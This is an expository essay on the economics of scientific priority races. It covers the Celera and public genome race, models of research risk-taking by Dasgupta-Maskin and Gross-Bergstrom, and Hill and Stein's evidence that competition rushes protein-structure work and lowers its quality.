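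Both teams published a much rougher sequence than the public project had first planned. The public team's 2001 paper estimated that humans have 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes, and in 2004 the team used the finished sequence to lower this to 20,000 to 25,000. But readers knew they were using a draft, and early access to an imperfect sequence was worth more to most of them than a long wait for a better one. The main reliability risk was that nobody would finish the sequence. Public funders paid for two more years of work after politicians and journals had handed out most of the credit. If they had relied on the priority rule alone, the sequence might have taken much longer to finish.

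### Credit, patents and public access

Celera clearly wanted profit. It sold its data, required a licence for any commercial use and filed provisional patent applications on thousands of genes, though most of the applications never became patents. But it also wanted scientific credit, or at least the reputation that comes with it. It published in *Science* and gave academic researchers free access to the sequence, on its website or on DVD, if they agreed not to redistribute it or use it commercially.

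Celera got much of the credit for the genome while keeping control over how people used it, so it earned rewards from both of Dasgupta and David's systems. This is a problem for the claim that credit requires disclosure. Disclosure is a matter of degree, and journals and colleagues decide how much to demand in return for credit.

Credit mattered to the public team too. Carraro and colleagues describe a sometimes nasty dispute over who deserved it and whose sequence was more complete and accurate. Still, the public team posted its data every day, which it would not have done if it cared only about winning, since its rival Celera was one of the heaviest users. The laboratories were not entirely free to choose, because they expected trouble with future grants if they broke the Bermuda rules. The stated purpose of those rules was to encourage research and make the data as useful to society as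 possible, and they may also have been meant to discourage gene patents.

It is hard to tell whether the public project's scientists rushed to a draft for credit or to keep access free, because either motive would have made them hurry. Those who wanted credit had to keep up with Celera, and those who wanted free access had to sequence genes before Celera could restrict their use by contract. What they did after February 2001 is better evidence of their motives. Celera stopped once it had a draft to sell, while the public project spent two years filling gaps and releasing genes that Celera already had. This work could bring little priority for the sequence as a whole, so the project probably continued more because it was committed to a complete public sequence and had money set aside for it.

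### What Celera's rights did to later research

Between 2001 and 2003, anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's 1,682 genes had to negotiate a licence. Williams asked whether this discouraged research. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

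Those differences might only mean that Celera's genes were less interesting. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and scientists had written fewer papers about Celera's genes before anyone sequenced them. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time. Research on a gene increased in the first year after the public project sequenced it, which ended Celera's control. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it a year, and the chance that they knew of at least a tentative link between the gene and a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower.

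A further test compared the Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research before 2001, so the extra year under Celera's control was close to accidental. Both groups were soon the subject of similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge about the genes released later stayed behind. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of about one year of research for each extra year of control.

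Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%. This is a large effect for rights that lasted two years at most and left academics free to use the data. Failed negotiations are a likely cause. A company planning a diagnostic test might not have agreed on terms with Celera, for example because Celera could not tell how much the test would cost to develop. The possibility of later patents may also have discouraged work on these genes.

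Williams does not conclude that Celera's entry did more harm than good. Losing 20% to 30% of the research on 6% of genes means losing less than 2% of research on all genes, if Celera's genes would otherwise have attracted as much work as the rest. Getting the whole genome even a few months sooner could have been worth more than that. The estimate is stronger evidence about how to pay a company once it has entered the race. Williams suggests that a lump sum might have worked better than the rights Celera chose, for instance if a government had bought the company out and released its genes at once.

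## Why a prize for the winner alone makes risky projects attractive

How a race rewards its winner also affects which projects researchers choose. Under winner-take-all, a team that comes a close second gets no more than a team that fails completely. A very bad result is therefore little worse than a narrow loss, while an exceptionally good one may win the whole prize, so a gamble can attract even people who don't enjoy risk. However, the effect depends on the kind of gamble, and most evidence on scientists' behavior suggests that they are cautious.

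### Two laboratories and one prize

Dasgupta and Maskin worked out the argument in *The simple economics of research portfolios*. In their model, two laboratories work on the same problem and each chooses a project. A project yields a result of quality *x*, which nobody knows in advance. Quality can also stand for speed, so a higher *x* means an earlier result. Society uses only the better of the two results. The laboratory that produced it receives its full value, and the other receives nothing.

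A prize for the winner alone rewards the winner for more than it contributes. If one laboratory produces a result worth 5 and its rival produces one worth 4, society is only 1 better off than it would have been with the rival alone. The winner still receives 5, including 4 that the rival would otherwise have received. Dasgupta and Maskin show that laboratories competing for such a prize tend to spend too much, choose projects that are too similar and take too much risk.

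An invented example illustrates the overspending. Suppose each laboratory is certain to produce a result worth 4.5 and a coin toss decides the winner, so each expects 2.25. If one laboratory can raise its result to 4.6, it will certainly win, and its expected payoff will rise by 2.35. It would spend almost that much on an improvement worth 0.1 to society. If *x* stands for speed, racing laboratories may spend a great deal to finish slightly sooner.

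Laboratories choose projects that are too similar because a laboratory that tries something different gets only part of the benefit to society of having an alternative if the popular approach fails. Suppose two laboratories use the same approach, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. Each expects 25% of the prize on average. If one laboratory switched to an independent approach with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them solves the problem would rise from 50% to 65%. But the laboratory that switched would expect only 22.5% of the prize, so it keeps using the popular approach.

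Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics' projects are "far too similar". This is compatible with Kitcher's argument that prizes spread researchers out, because the two analyses make different comparisons. Kitcher compared prize-seekers with researchers who all choose the project most likely to succeed, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin compared them with the best possible mix of projects.

### A gamble with the same average

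The finding about risk concerns a mean-preserving spread, which is a change that makes outcomes more variable and leaves their average the same. Dasgupta and Maskin show that competing laboratories choose too much of this kind of risk if

1 + (*x*/*f*)(d*f*/d*x*) > 0.

Here *f* is the probability density of a laboratory's results, which is roughly how likely the laboratory is to get a result close to *x*. When quality rises by 1%, the density must fall by less than 1%, so very good results can't be too rare compared with slightly worse ones.

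A laboratory's gamble affects its rival in two ways. It may succeed and beat a good result that would otherwise have won, or it may fail and let the rival win with a poor result. Because the prize equals the quality of the winning result, the wins the rival loses are worth more than the ones it gains. If good results are common enough, the rival is worse off on average, and the gambling laboratory ignores this loss.

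The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the argument to hold. A bell curve violates it in the upper tail, where good results quickly become rare. But if two laboratories have bell curves with the same average and one curve widens, the other laboratory still loses on average.

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a rival laboratory whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other laboratory can choose the same safe project or a gamble whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both projects average 4.5. If the rival's result is 5, it always beats the safe project but loses to the gamble a third of the time. If the rival's result is 4, it always loses to the safe project but beats the gamble a third of the time. Dasgupta and Maskin don't work out the average payoffs, which are as follows, before any costs.

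| | Laboratory plays safe | Laboratory gambles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's payoff | 2.333 | 2.611 | +0.278 |
| Rival's payoff | 2.333 | 2.278 | −0.056 |
| Value to society | 4.667 | 4.889 | +0.222 |

Society also gains from the gamble, because it uses only the better result and can ignore a bad outcome. The risk is excessive only if its extra cost exceeds that gain. In the model, unusual projects cost more. If the gamble cost an extra 0.25, the laboratory would still choose it, and society would lose 0.028.

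Credit for a discovery often works more like a fixed prize, since a Nobel Prize is worth the same however far ahead the winner was. With one rival, a laboratory then has a 0.5 probability of winning whether it gambles or plays safe. With nine safe rivals, its probability of winning is 0.10 if it plays safe and 0.37 if it gambles. The best of nine safe results averages 4.9, so an ordinary result rarely wins, while the gamble has a one in three chance of beating 5, which no safe project can do.

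The rivals can make the same calculation. If all ten laboratories gamble, none has an advantage and each is back to a one in ten chance of winning. Each still has a reason to keep gambling, because a laboratory that returned to the safe project would win only about once in 200 races. Society may still benefit, since the best of ten gambles averages 5.73, compared with 4.91 for the best of ten safe results. It benefits overall if the ten gambles together cost less than the difference of 0.82.

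These calculations assume that everyone can tell which result is better. If readers can't, a poor result may win because it came first, and the gamble then adds to reliability risk. These gambles affect only the laboratories and the people who use their results. But a laboratory that gives up safety for speed, as a frontier AI laboratory might, puts outsiders at risk.

### Why the shape of the gamble matters

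In the example above, very good and very bad outcomes are equally likely, and this symmetry matters a great deal. In *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, Klette and de Meza (1986) found that when invention times in a patent race are spread symmetrically around the average, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) showed that without this symmetry, the gap between what firms choose and what is best for society depends on how much firms dislike risk and on skewness, meaning whether the unusual outcomes lie mostly on the early or the late side.

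In an invented example, a rival is certain to make a discovery in 10 months. A laboratory can choose a method that is also certain to take 10 months, or either of two gambles that take 10 months on average.

| Project | Possible times | Chance of winning | Average time saved for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 months | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long shot | 1 month (10%) or 11 months (90%) | 0.1 | 0.9 months |
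| Usually faster | 9 months (90%) or 19 months (10%) | 0.9 | 0.9 months |

The two gambles are equally good for society, but a laboratory that wants a fixed prize would choose the project that is usually a little faster over the long shot at a breakthrough, because winning by nine months earns no more than winning by one. The long shot becomes attractive only when there are many rivals. If 19 rivals are all certain to finish in 10 months, a laboratory that also chooses the safe project has a 1-in-20 chance of winning, and the long shot doubles that to 1 in 10.

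Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, concluded that competing firms take too little risk, the opposite of Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion. A firm that discovers something its rivals would also have discovered may win the prize but adds little for society. This happens most often with safe projects, because rivals are likely to succeed at them too, so competition over-rewards safe projects the most. The four researchers who shared a prize in the earlier example all chose the stronger approach for the same reason.

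These results are compatible because they concern different choices. A prize for the winner alone encourages gambles that raise the chance of finishing ahead of the others. But it can also discourage projects that will probably fail, even when success would be very valuable, so the priority rule doesn't make researchers bolder in general.

A team's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a long race plays safe and the team behind gambles because it has little to lose. The genome race fits this fairly well, since Celera started eight years late and chose the riskier method. But Celera also needed a cheap method, so it might have made the same choice without a rival.

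A race can even drive researchers away from a risky project that they would otherwise continue. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a research line that promises a large reward but may be a dead end. They can also switch to a safe line with a small, certain reward. Everyone can see a success, but only the firm that hits a dead end knows about it. That firm switches to the safe line without telling its rival, which wastes time on the risky one.

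The rival knows this could happen. The longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects that the other firm has hit a dead end and moved on, so it may abandon the risky line even if the line is not a dead end. Akcigit and Liu call this a "flight to safety". The less productive firm always leaves first. The problem would disappear if both firms shared their failures, but each has a reason not to as long as the safe line has any value.

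This kind of secrecy also occurs in pure mathematics. Akcigit and Liu recount that Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months to hide this work. When Timothy Gowers instead invited others to work on a problem openly on a blog, 27 people solved it in 37 days, and nobody had to repeat another person's failed attempt. One success does not show that open work is generally faster, and Gowers's problem was surely easier than Fermat's.

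### Contests between people working on different problems

Scientists also compete when they work on different problems, because they want the same jobs, prizes and places in famous journals. Nobody gets scooped in such a contest, so it isn't a priority race, but only the best results win. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (2025), by the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom, models how this kind of contest affects risk-taking. In the model, each researcher chooses a project with a probability *p* of success, and projects with a lower *p* are worth more if they succeed. Only the most valuable successes win prizes.

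A researcher therefore wins if the project succeeds and enough prizes remain after successful researchers with riskier projects have taken theirs. Suppose a large field has prizes for a quarter of its members and everyone chooses a project with an even chance of success. Half of them succeed and draw lots for the prizes, so each researcher starts with a 25% chance of winning. Someone who chose a slightly riskier project would rank above everyone else if it succeeded, and so would win almost half the time. Everyone has the same reason to take a little more risk, so they keep doing so until they all choose projects with a 25% chance of success.

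Researchers stop taking on more risk at that point because the number of successes then matches the number of prizes. A safer project would succeed more often, but there would be no prize left for it, and a riskier one would only fail more often. Choices vary more in a small field because a cautious researcher can hope that enough of those with riskier projects will fail.

The participants' chances of winning are no better at the end than at the start, but fewer projects succeed, and those that do are more valuable. Whether science gains overall depends on how much more a risky success is worth. This difference in value doesn't affect the 25% figure, which depends only on the number of prizes. Gross and Bergstrom have therefore shown that competition increases risk-taking, but not that the resulting level is the right one.

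Established researchers can often stay out of the contest. In the voluntary version, any successful study can earn a reward of 1 in an ordinary journal, even if an elite journal rejects it. The elite journal adds a premium for the best studies. If it has room for a quarter of the field, researchers divide as follows.

| Elite premium | Share who gamble | Gamblers' chance of success | Share who play safe | Projects that succeed |
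|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

With a premium of 1, a gambler has an even chance of a reward of 2 and a safe player is certain of 1, so they do equally well on average. A higher premium draws in more gamblers, and the added competition means each gambler has to choose a riskier project to stand out. The elite journal publishes the same number of papers throughout, but the share of all projects that produce anything falls from 75% to 25%. Until the premium passes 3, researchers are no better off on average, because the extra failures cancel out the larger rewards.

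Even mild competition encourages some risk-taking. Gross and Bergstrom compare ten assistant professors, nine of whom will get promoted, with ten postdocs competing for three jobs. Their formulas imply that none of the assistant professors would choose a project with less than about an 81% chance of success, but more than half would choose one close to that limit. The postdocs may choose projects with as little as a 27% chance. An assistant professor and a postdoc who work on the same project can therefore disagree about how risky it should be.

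The assumption that judges rank results perfectly is the one most likely to exaggerate these effects. Gross and Bergstrom point out that researchers have less reason to take risks when judging is noisier. If hiring committees could only tell success from failure, everyone would choose the safest project available.

### How cautious scientists are

Risky projects would be common if contests like these decided most of what scientists do. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked for such projects in almost 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They counted two chemicals as linked when the same paper dealt with both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated one from earlier papers, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number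 of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Foster and colleagues argue that chemists missed many opportunities, though most untried links are no doubt useless.

Among published papers, novel ones received more citations. In their first three years, papers with only known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. For a scientist who wants as many citations as possible, a project on a new link is therefore worthwhile only if it is at least 76% as likely to be published as a conservative one. For a project on a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are below these thresholds, so that conservative projects bring more citations on average.

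This is plausible, but they could not check it, because failed projects produce no papers. For the same reason, scientists may take more risks than the published record suggests. If new links were half as likely as repeated ones to reach publication, they would make up about a quarter of what scientists tried, compared with a seventh of what they published.

Scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify. Foster and colleagues think the hope of extraordinary recognition best explains this. In the 30 years before their awards, winners of 137 prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than other authors. This fits the idea that large rewards for a few people encourage risk-taking. However, a list of winners leaves out everyone whose risky projects failed, so it cannot show how often such projects succeed or whether prizes motivated them.

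Funders seem to discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied renewals of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far the work departed from the investigator's earlier research. On every measure, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews work by Veugelers and colleagues, who found that applicants with a record of risky research were also less likely to win grants, even if their papers were highly cited.

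Changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage even without a grant committee. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. This may be partly because they lack expertise in the new area, in which case staying in their field is sensible for them and often for science.

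Too much caution can also harm science even when scientists don't fear failure. Mandler (2017), in *The Benefits of Risky Science*, argues that scientists who choose the project with the highest expected value will pick slight variations on existing work too often. A new line of research may look worse at first but lead to better projects later. Because other scientists can follow up the successes and drop the failures, a new line can be worth more to science than to the person who starts it.

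### Failure that looks like idleness

Since nobody can easily tell an unlucky scientist from a lazy one, rewards have to depend on results. Gross and Bergstrom's earlier model in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024) shows that such rewards also punish scientists whose risky projects fail. The scientific community could make up for this by paying much more for major discoveries, but then scientists' livelihoods would depend heavily on luck.

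In a numerical example, a scientist chooses effort *e* and risk *r*, each between 0 and 1. The project yields a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and such results have an average value of *r*. Average output is therefore *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*). It is highest, at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as they can and choose projects that fail half the time. Under the reward scheme that scientists would prefer, they work less, take less risk and produce about 0.203, or 19% less.

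If colleagues could see how hard everyone worked, this loss would disappear. They could reward every hard-working scientist equally, whether or not the project succeeded, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. An outsider who cared only about output could also fix the problem by rewarding great discoveries more and modest ones less, which would bring rewards closer to winner-take-all. But scientists largely set their own rewards when they hire and review one another, and Gross and Bergstrom argue that scientists would reject that scheme because it would leave them worse off.

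In the model, each scientist has a single project, but real scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one, so they need less protection from bad luck than the model implies. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that rewards reduce risk also covers only the case where effort affects nothing but the chance of publication, though they expect the result to hold more widely.

Tenure offers a partial test, because it protects a scientist's salary from failure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and research trajectories*, followed more than 12,000 US academics in 15 disciplines. After getting tenure, they did more novel and risky work but produced fewer highly cited papers. The shift toward riskier work supports the view that insecure scientists avoid risk. It fits less well with the contest model, in which people competing for scarce jobs should gamble more than tenured professors,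 who can opt out of the competition. The evidence isn't decisive, because novelty is only a rough measure of risk, and either bolder projects or less effort could explain the fall in highly cited papers.

Worry about reputation may do less harm than people assume. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) presents a model in which it doesn't make scientists more cautious overall, as long as a safe project reveals nothing about a scientist's ability and failures are as visible as successes. In the same model, keeping more failures on the record makes scientists with high reputations less cautious. One way to do this is through Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its design, before anyone knows the results. Gross and Bergstrom warn that approving studies in advance may disadvantage ideas that most colleagues doubt.

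### Which laboratories train the next generation

A field can also become more cautious even if nobody in it changes their mind. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a community of 100 laboratories, half conservative and half risk-taking. Conservative laboratories succeeded 80% of the time and earned one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories succeeded less often, and some never did, but they earned between 2 and 20 units per success. As old laboratories closed, students from the laboratories with the most credit opened new ones and copied their teachers' attitude to risk.

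This process often favoured risk-taking laboratories. When a risky success was worth 10 units, risk-taking and conservative laboratories took over equally often, although risk-takers earned only about 0.5 units per round on average and conservative laboratories earned 0.8. Most risk-takers did badly, but the few that did best had more credit than any conservative laboratory, and they trained the next generation. Stronger competition increased the effect, because only the very top laboratories then placed their students.

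The spread of risk-taking also depended on how often students inherited their teacher's chance of success. A student can learn to describe another species of newt as well as the teacher did, but Einstein's students couldn't expect to match his discoveries. In the simulations, students who left a successful risk-taking laboratory often started again with a new project and new, usually poor, odds. Conservative laboratories took over more often when fewer students inherited their teacher's odds.

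O'Connor offers this only as a possible cause of caution, and the simulations leave out the short deadlines that young scientists face. Still, the simulations suggest that larger rewards for risky successes might achieve less than funders hope. A big prize can help one bold laboratory train many students, but most of those students will then have to find a promising risky project of their own.

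## What winners gain and what haste costs in protein research

Most of the models so far assume that the winner of a race takes all the credit and that researchers know how likely they are to lose. They also deal mainly with project risk and leave out the reliability risk from rushing. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is one of the few fields where economists can test these assumptions. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the field's priority premium, the extra credit the first team receives over the second. Their *Race to the Bottom* measures how haste affects the quality of the work.

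### How a database reveals races

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Most structural biologists find this shape with X-rays, as the King's group tried to do for DNA. They grow crystals of the protein, mostly by trial and error, and build a model of the atoms that fits the X-ray data. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018.

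Races are hard to find in most fields. Two papers on one topic rarely address exactly the same question, outsiders can't easily judge how much they overlap, and losing teams often leave no record. In structural biology, each project has one right answer, and the archive groups proteins by how closely their amino acid chains match. The archive records the day a team deposits a structure and keeps the structure hidden, even from the journal's editors and reviewers, until the paper appears or a year has passed. A team that deposits its structure before a rival's becomes public must therefore have finished without seeing the rival's result. Because the archive releases every structure after a year at the latest, a team leaves a record even if it gives up on the paper.

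In 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University in the Netherlands both worked out how the same two proteins fit together. Leiden had collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, which has far less prestige, and received 39.

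Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects in the archive. They left out races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart, because the order was unclear. Winners came from top universities somewhat more often, and comparing them with losers would be misleading if better teams usually won. But based on the teams' records, winners would be expected to receive only about 6% more citations than losers, and adjusting for those records barely changed the results.

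### What the losers keep

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Published at all | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in one of ten leading journals | 32% | 6 points lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 on average | 21% fewer |
| Among the most cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

A losing paper gets about 79 citations for every 100 that the winner gets, or 44% of the pair's total. This split is much closer to Strevens's alternative of rewarding every success than to winner-take-all, so in this field the priority rule probably does less to draw scientists towards the stronger approach than his model implies.

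When the two structures became public within about a month of each other, the second paper received as many citations as the first, although Arago thought that minutes could decide priority. When the gap was about eight months, the second paper received roughly half as many. The delay may not have caused all of that difference, since discouraged teams may also take longer to publish.

Most of the penalty seems to come from editors and reviewers. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Leading journals rarely accept a paper that a rival has already beaten. Of the losing papers that do appear in them, about 90% were already under review when the rival's structure became public.

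Teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own could still change their plans. On average they took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited. They put more structures into their papers, wrote more about what the protein does and more often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Strevens assumed that a second success adds little, but these teams found ways to add more. They were probably unusually determined, because teams that gave up at this stage do not appear in the archive.

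### Careers and reputation

Losing a race also seems to affect careers. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams published about as many papers as those on winning teams, but received 20% fewer citations for them. The loss was 34% for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16% for everyone else. The share of novices who published anything more in the life sciences was 47% among winners and about 6 percentage points lower among losers. This difference may account for much of the 34%, because someone who stops publishing receives no citations for later work. Over ten years the effects were smaller and less certain.

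Credit also depends on the teams' reputations. Hill and Stein classified each team's reputation as high or low, based on the citations that its record and university would predict. Between teams of similar reputation, the winner received about 55% of the pair's citations. A high-reputation team that beat a low-reputation one received 65%, but a low-reputation team that beat a high-reputation one received only 46%.

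If the two effects add together, coming first adds about 5 percentage points and a better reputation about 10. Busy editors and readers may use a team's name to judge papers they have no time to study. The structures were of similar quality, although high-reputation teams may have written better papers about them. Well-connected scientists also had an advantage in Rubin and Schneider's simulations, but there the two discoveries came at the same time, whereas in the protein data reputation outweighs a clear lead.

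### The danger scientists expect

In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then to imagine that a rival had scooped it with a paper in *Science*. The 822 who replied were much too pessimistic about the effects of being scooped.

| | Scientists' estimate | All projects in the archive | Most comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
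| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because it covers races in which at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned early that it had lost. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the archive shows only when another team has solved nearly the same protein, while a biologist may also feel scooped by a paper that reaches similar conclusions in another way. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more willing to answer.

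Even so, the gap is very large. A scientist who sees a 27% chance of losing 59% of the citations expects to lose 16% on average, while the figures for comparable projects imply an average loss of about 1%.

Scientists decide when to publish based on how large they believe the penalty for being scooped is, so they can rush even if the actual penalty is small. Reducing the penalty may therefore not help much unless scientists notice. For example, some journals have promised to consider scooped papers, but a biologist who hasn't heard of the promise will hurry as before. Hill and Stein hope their figures will reassure people.

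Scientists may overestimate the danger of being scooped, but some of their fear is reasonable. A novice may care more about staying in science than about citations to one paper. Low-reputation scientists were slightly more pessimistic than others, and they do receive less credit. The 3% figure also covers only the last few months of a project, after the team has finished its structure, so it doesn't measure the risk a team would face if it first spent another six months improving the structure.

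### Why important proteins may get less care

Hill and Stein model this decision in *Race to the Bottom*. Two scientists may be working on the same project. Its potential *P* is the credit a perfect version would earn. Each scientist first decides how much to invest in getting started, for instance by trying to grow a crystal. More investment makes success at this stage more likely, and *g* is the probability that the rival succeeds. A scientist who has started then chooses the maturation time *m*, which is how long to spend improving the result before publishing it. Quality *Q* rises with *m*, but more and more slowly.

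The finished project is worth *P* × *Q*. The first scientist to publish receives a share *θ*₁ of this value, and the second receives a smaller share *θ*₂. Each scientist knows only that the other began within a time Δ of their own start.

A scientist with no rival should keep working as long as quality improves faster than delay reduces the value of the credit. If delay reduces it at a rate *r*, the right moment to publish is when

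*Q*′/*Q* = *r*,

where *Q*′ is the rate at which quality is rising. With a possible rival, each extra day also brings a danger of coming second. In an appendix, Hill and Stein show that both scientists then publish when

*Q*′/*Q* = *r* + *d*/(Δ(2*θ*₁ − *d*)), with *d* = *g* × (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

The added term represents how much scientists stand to lose from that danger. It grows when a rival is more likely or the priority premium is larger, and it shrinks when the two scientists may have started at very different times. When the term is larger, scientists stop earlier, while quality is still rising quickly.

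An invented example shows how much the size of the premium matters. Suppose that quality is 1 − e^(−*m*), with *m* in years, that delay reduces the payoff by 10% a year, that there is a 50% chance that a rival is in the race, and that Δ is half a year.

| How the two papers share the credit | Maturation time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 56–44, as in the citation data | 1.7 years | 82% |
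| 71–29, as surveyed scientists expect | 1.2 years | 69% |
| Winner-take-all | 0.8 years | 57% |

In this example, scientists who overestimate the premium publish about half a year sooner than those who know its true size, and their work is clearly worse. They would hurry even more if they also overestimated the chance of having a rival.

The potential *P* does not appear in either rule for when to publish, so without rivals a scientist would spend as long on a famous protein as on an obscure one. Potential matters because both scientists invest more in starting a project that promises more credit. Each is then more likely to face a rival, and the greater risk of being scooped shortens the maturation time. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their least careful work on the problems they consider most important.

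This is worse for society than for the scientists. Society benefits equally whichever of them wins, so the best maturation time for society is the one a scientist would choose with no rival. This assumes that delay harms society no more than it harms the scientist. If doctors urgently needed a structure during an epidemic, some haste would be worth the loss of quality.

### Faster and rougher structures

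Hill and Stein tested the model on 20,434 structures, each the first in the archive for its protein. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. These rough predictions explain about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation rankings.

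They combined three measures of quality, which the archive calculates or checks itself. The first, resolution, is the smallest distance that the X-ray data can distinguish, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms a structure has almost no errors, and above 4 the positions of individual atoms are meaningless. The second is how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third is the number of places where the chain bends at implausible angles. None of the three depends on how interesting the protein is, so they measure quality better than citations do.

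The main comparison is between structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential, excluding groups that care less about priority. The chance of a race was about 60% higher for the high-potential structures, though this was only a rise from about 6% to 10%. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Resolution alone was worse by roughly 0.3 ångströms, in a sample that averages 2.2.

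These differences could have other causes. The same scientist produced lower-quality structures for high-potential proteins than for others, so a preference for famous proteins among careless scientists is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more serious possibility is that high-potential proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for a protein's size, which strongly affects quality, reduced the estimated loss by only about a tenth. But size is only one source of difficulty, and some proteins are hard to crystallise for reasons nobody can predict.

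### Groups with less interest in priority

To separate haste from difficulty, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to solve as many different kinds of protein as possible so that later scientists can solve related ones more easily. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had much less to gain from coming first. If important proteins are simply harder to solve, the quality of these groups' work should fall as potential rises, just as steeply as it does for other scientists.

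Quality fell less steeply with potential among the structural-genomics groups. Their work on low-potential proteins was similar to that of other scientists, but a gap in quality opened as potential rose. By this comparison, competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. Haste would then explain a little over half of the original difference of 0.7. The rest could be due to the difficulty of the proteins, or the structural-genomics groups may also have cared somewhat about priority, in which case 0.4 underestimates the effect of competition.

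The estimate could also be too high. It rests on the assumption that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally for both kinds of scientist. But structural-genomics groups could choose among many targets, and their proteins were smaller and simpler on average. If they chose important proteins that were easy to solve, some of the gap reflects that choice. Because these groups usually had no paper to write, they also finished about a year sooner than other scientists, with no loss of quality. Maturation time is measured from the collection of X-ray data to the deposit, so it includes writing and leaves out much of the work of growing crystals.

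The weakest evidence comes from the actual races, in which scientists finished structures about five months sooner than other structures, but with practically the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that haste depends on the danger a scientist perceives, and that whether a race actually took place is a poor measure of this. A biologist may hurry because of a rival who doesn't exist, and the survey suggests that many biologists do.

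They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are about 3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because they matter more to medicine. Scientists solved their structures about two months faster, but the quality was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. If competition alone explains the lower quality, its effect must be large, because human proteins are only slightly more likely to be in a race. But a noisy measure of competition should hide the effects on time and quality about equally, and in the actual races it hid only the effect on quality. The evidence that racing speeds up the work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers quality.

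### An experiment with imaginary rivals

In 2023 Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned what each scientist read. Among 309 structural biologists, those who imagined a project fit for a top journal estimated a 72% chance that another team was working on something very similar, compared with 57% for those who imagined a project for a middling journal. Asked about a different project, scientists who believed they almost certainly had a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing it, compared with 17 months for those who believed they almost certainly had none.

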